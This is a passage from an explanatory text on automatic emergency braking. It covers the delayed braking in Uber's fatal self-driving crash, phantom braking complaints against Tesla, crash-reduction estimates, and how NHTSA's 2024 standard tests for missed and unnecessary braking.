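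About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called action suppression, to stop false alarms from causing sudden, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB identified this distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

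A rough calculation shows how much one second can matter. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, so it was some 23 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the danger. With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, the speed at impact would have been

√(19.4² − 2 × 7 × 23.3) ≈ 7 metres per second,

or about 26 km/h. The actual speed was about 63 km/h. The estimate ignores the fraction of a second that brakes need to reach full force, so the real reduction would have been smaller.

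Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. After the crash, the company removed action suppression and kept the Volvo's system active. Uber's delay had begun only once a collision was imminent, and it relied on an operator who wasn't watching the road. A delay limited to distant hazards might have been reasonable, because the car could have waited and still stopped in time.

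The changing labels also show a weakness in confirming detections over several frames. An unusual object, such as a person pushing a bicycle, may never satisfy a rule that requires the same label in every frame. For braking, it is usually enough to confirm that something solid is moving into the car's path.

### Braking for nothing

Cars that act on a detection without delay can brake when the road is clear, which drivers call phantom braking. On a motorway, the car behind can then crash into them. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Some drivers said it happened repeatedly on a single trip.

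That is about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but it isn't the rate of unnecessary braking. Most drivers who experience it probably never complain to the regulator, and one complaint can cover many incidents. As with the Kenwood figures, estimating the error rate requires a count of all incidents and a total to divide it by, such as distance driven.

Regulators and carmakers have better evidence on the benefits of automatic emergency braking. In 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which pools data from carmakers and US government sources, estimated that it had reduced equipped cars' crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49 per cent. The reduction was 46 per cent for cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023. These estimates don't include crashes in which the equipped car brakes for no reason and the car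 behind hits it, so they don't measure the net effect on all rear-end crashes.

The US braking standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 tests for both missed and unnecessary braking. Cars must brake for vehicles and pedestrians, including pedestrians in the dark. They must also drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars without braking sharply. These tests can identify cars that react to common lookalikes, but they can't establish that unnecessary braking is rare in ordinary traffic. If a car drives 100,000 kilometres without braking unnecessarily, its true rate could still be as high as about three events per 100,000 kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per 100,000 kilometres would therefore take about 300,000 kilometres of representative driving without any unnecessary braking.
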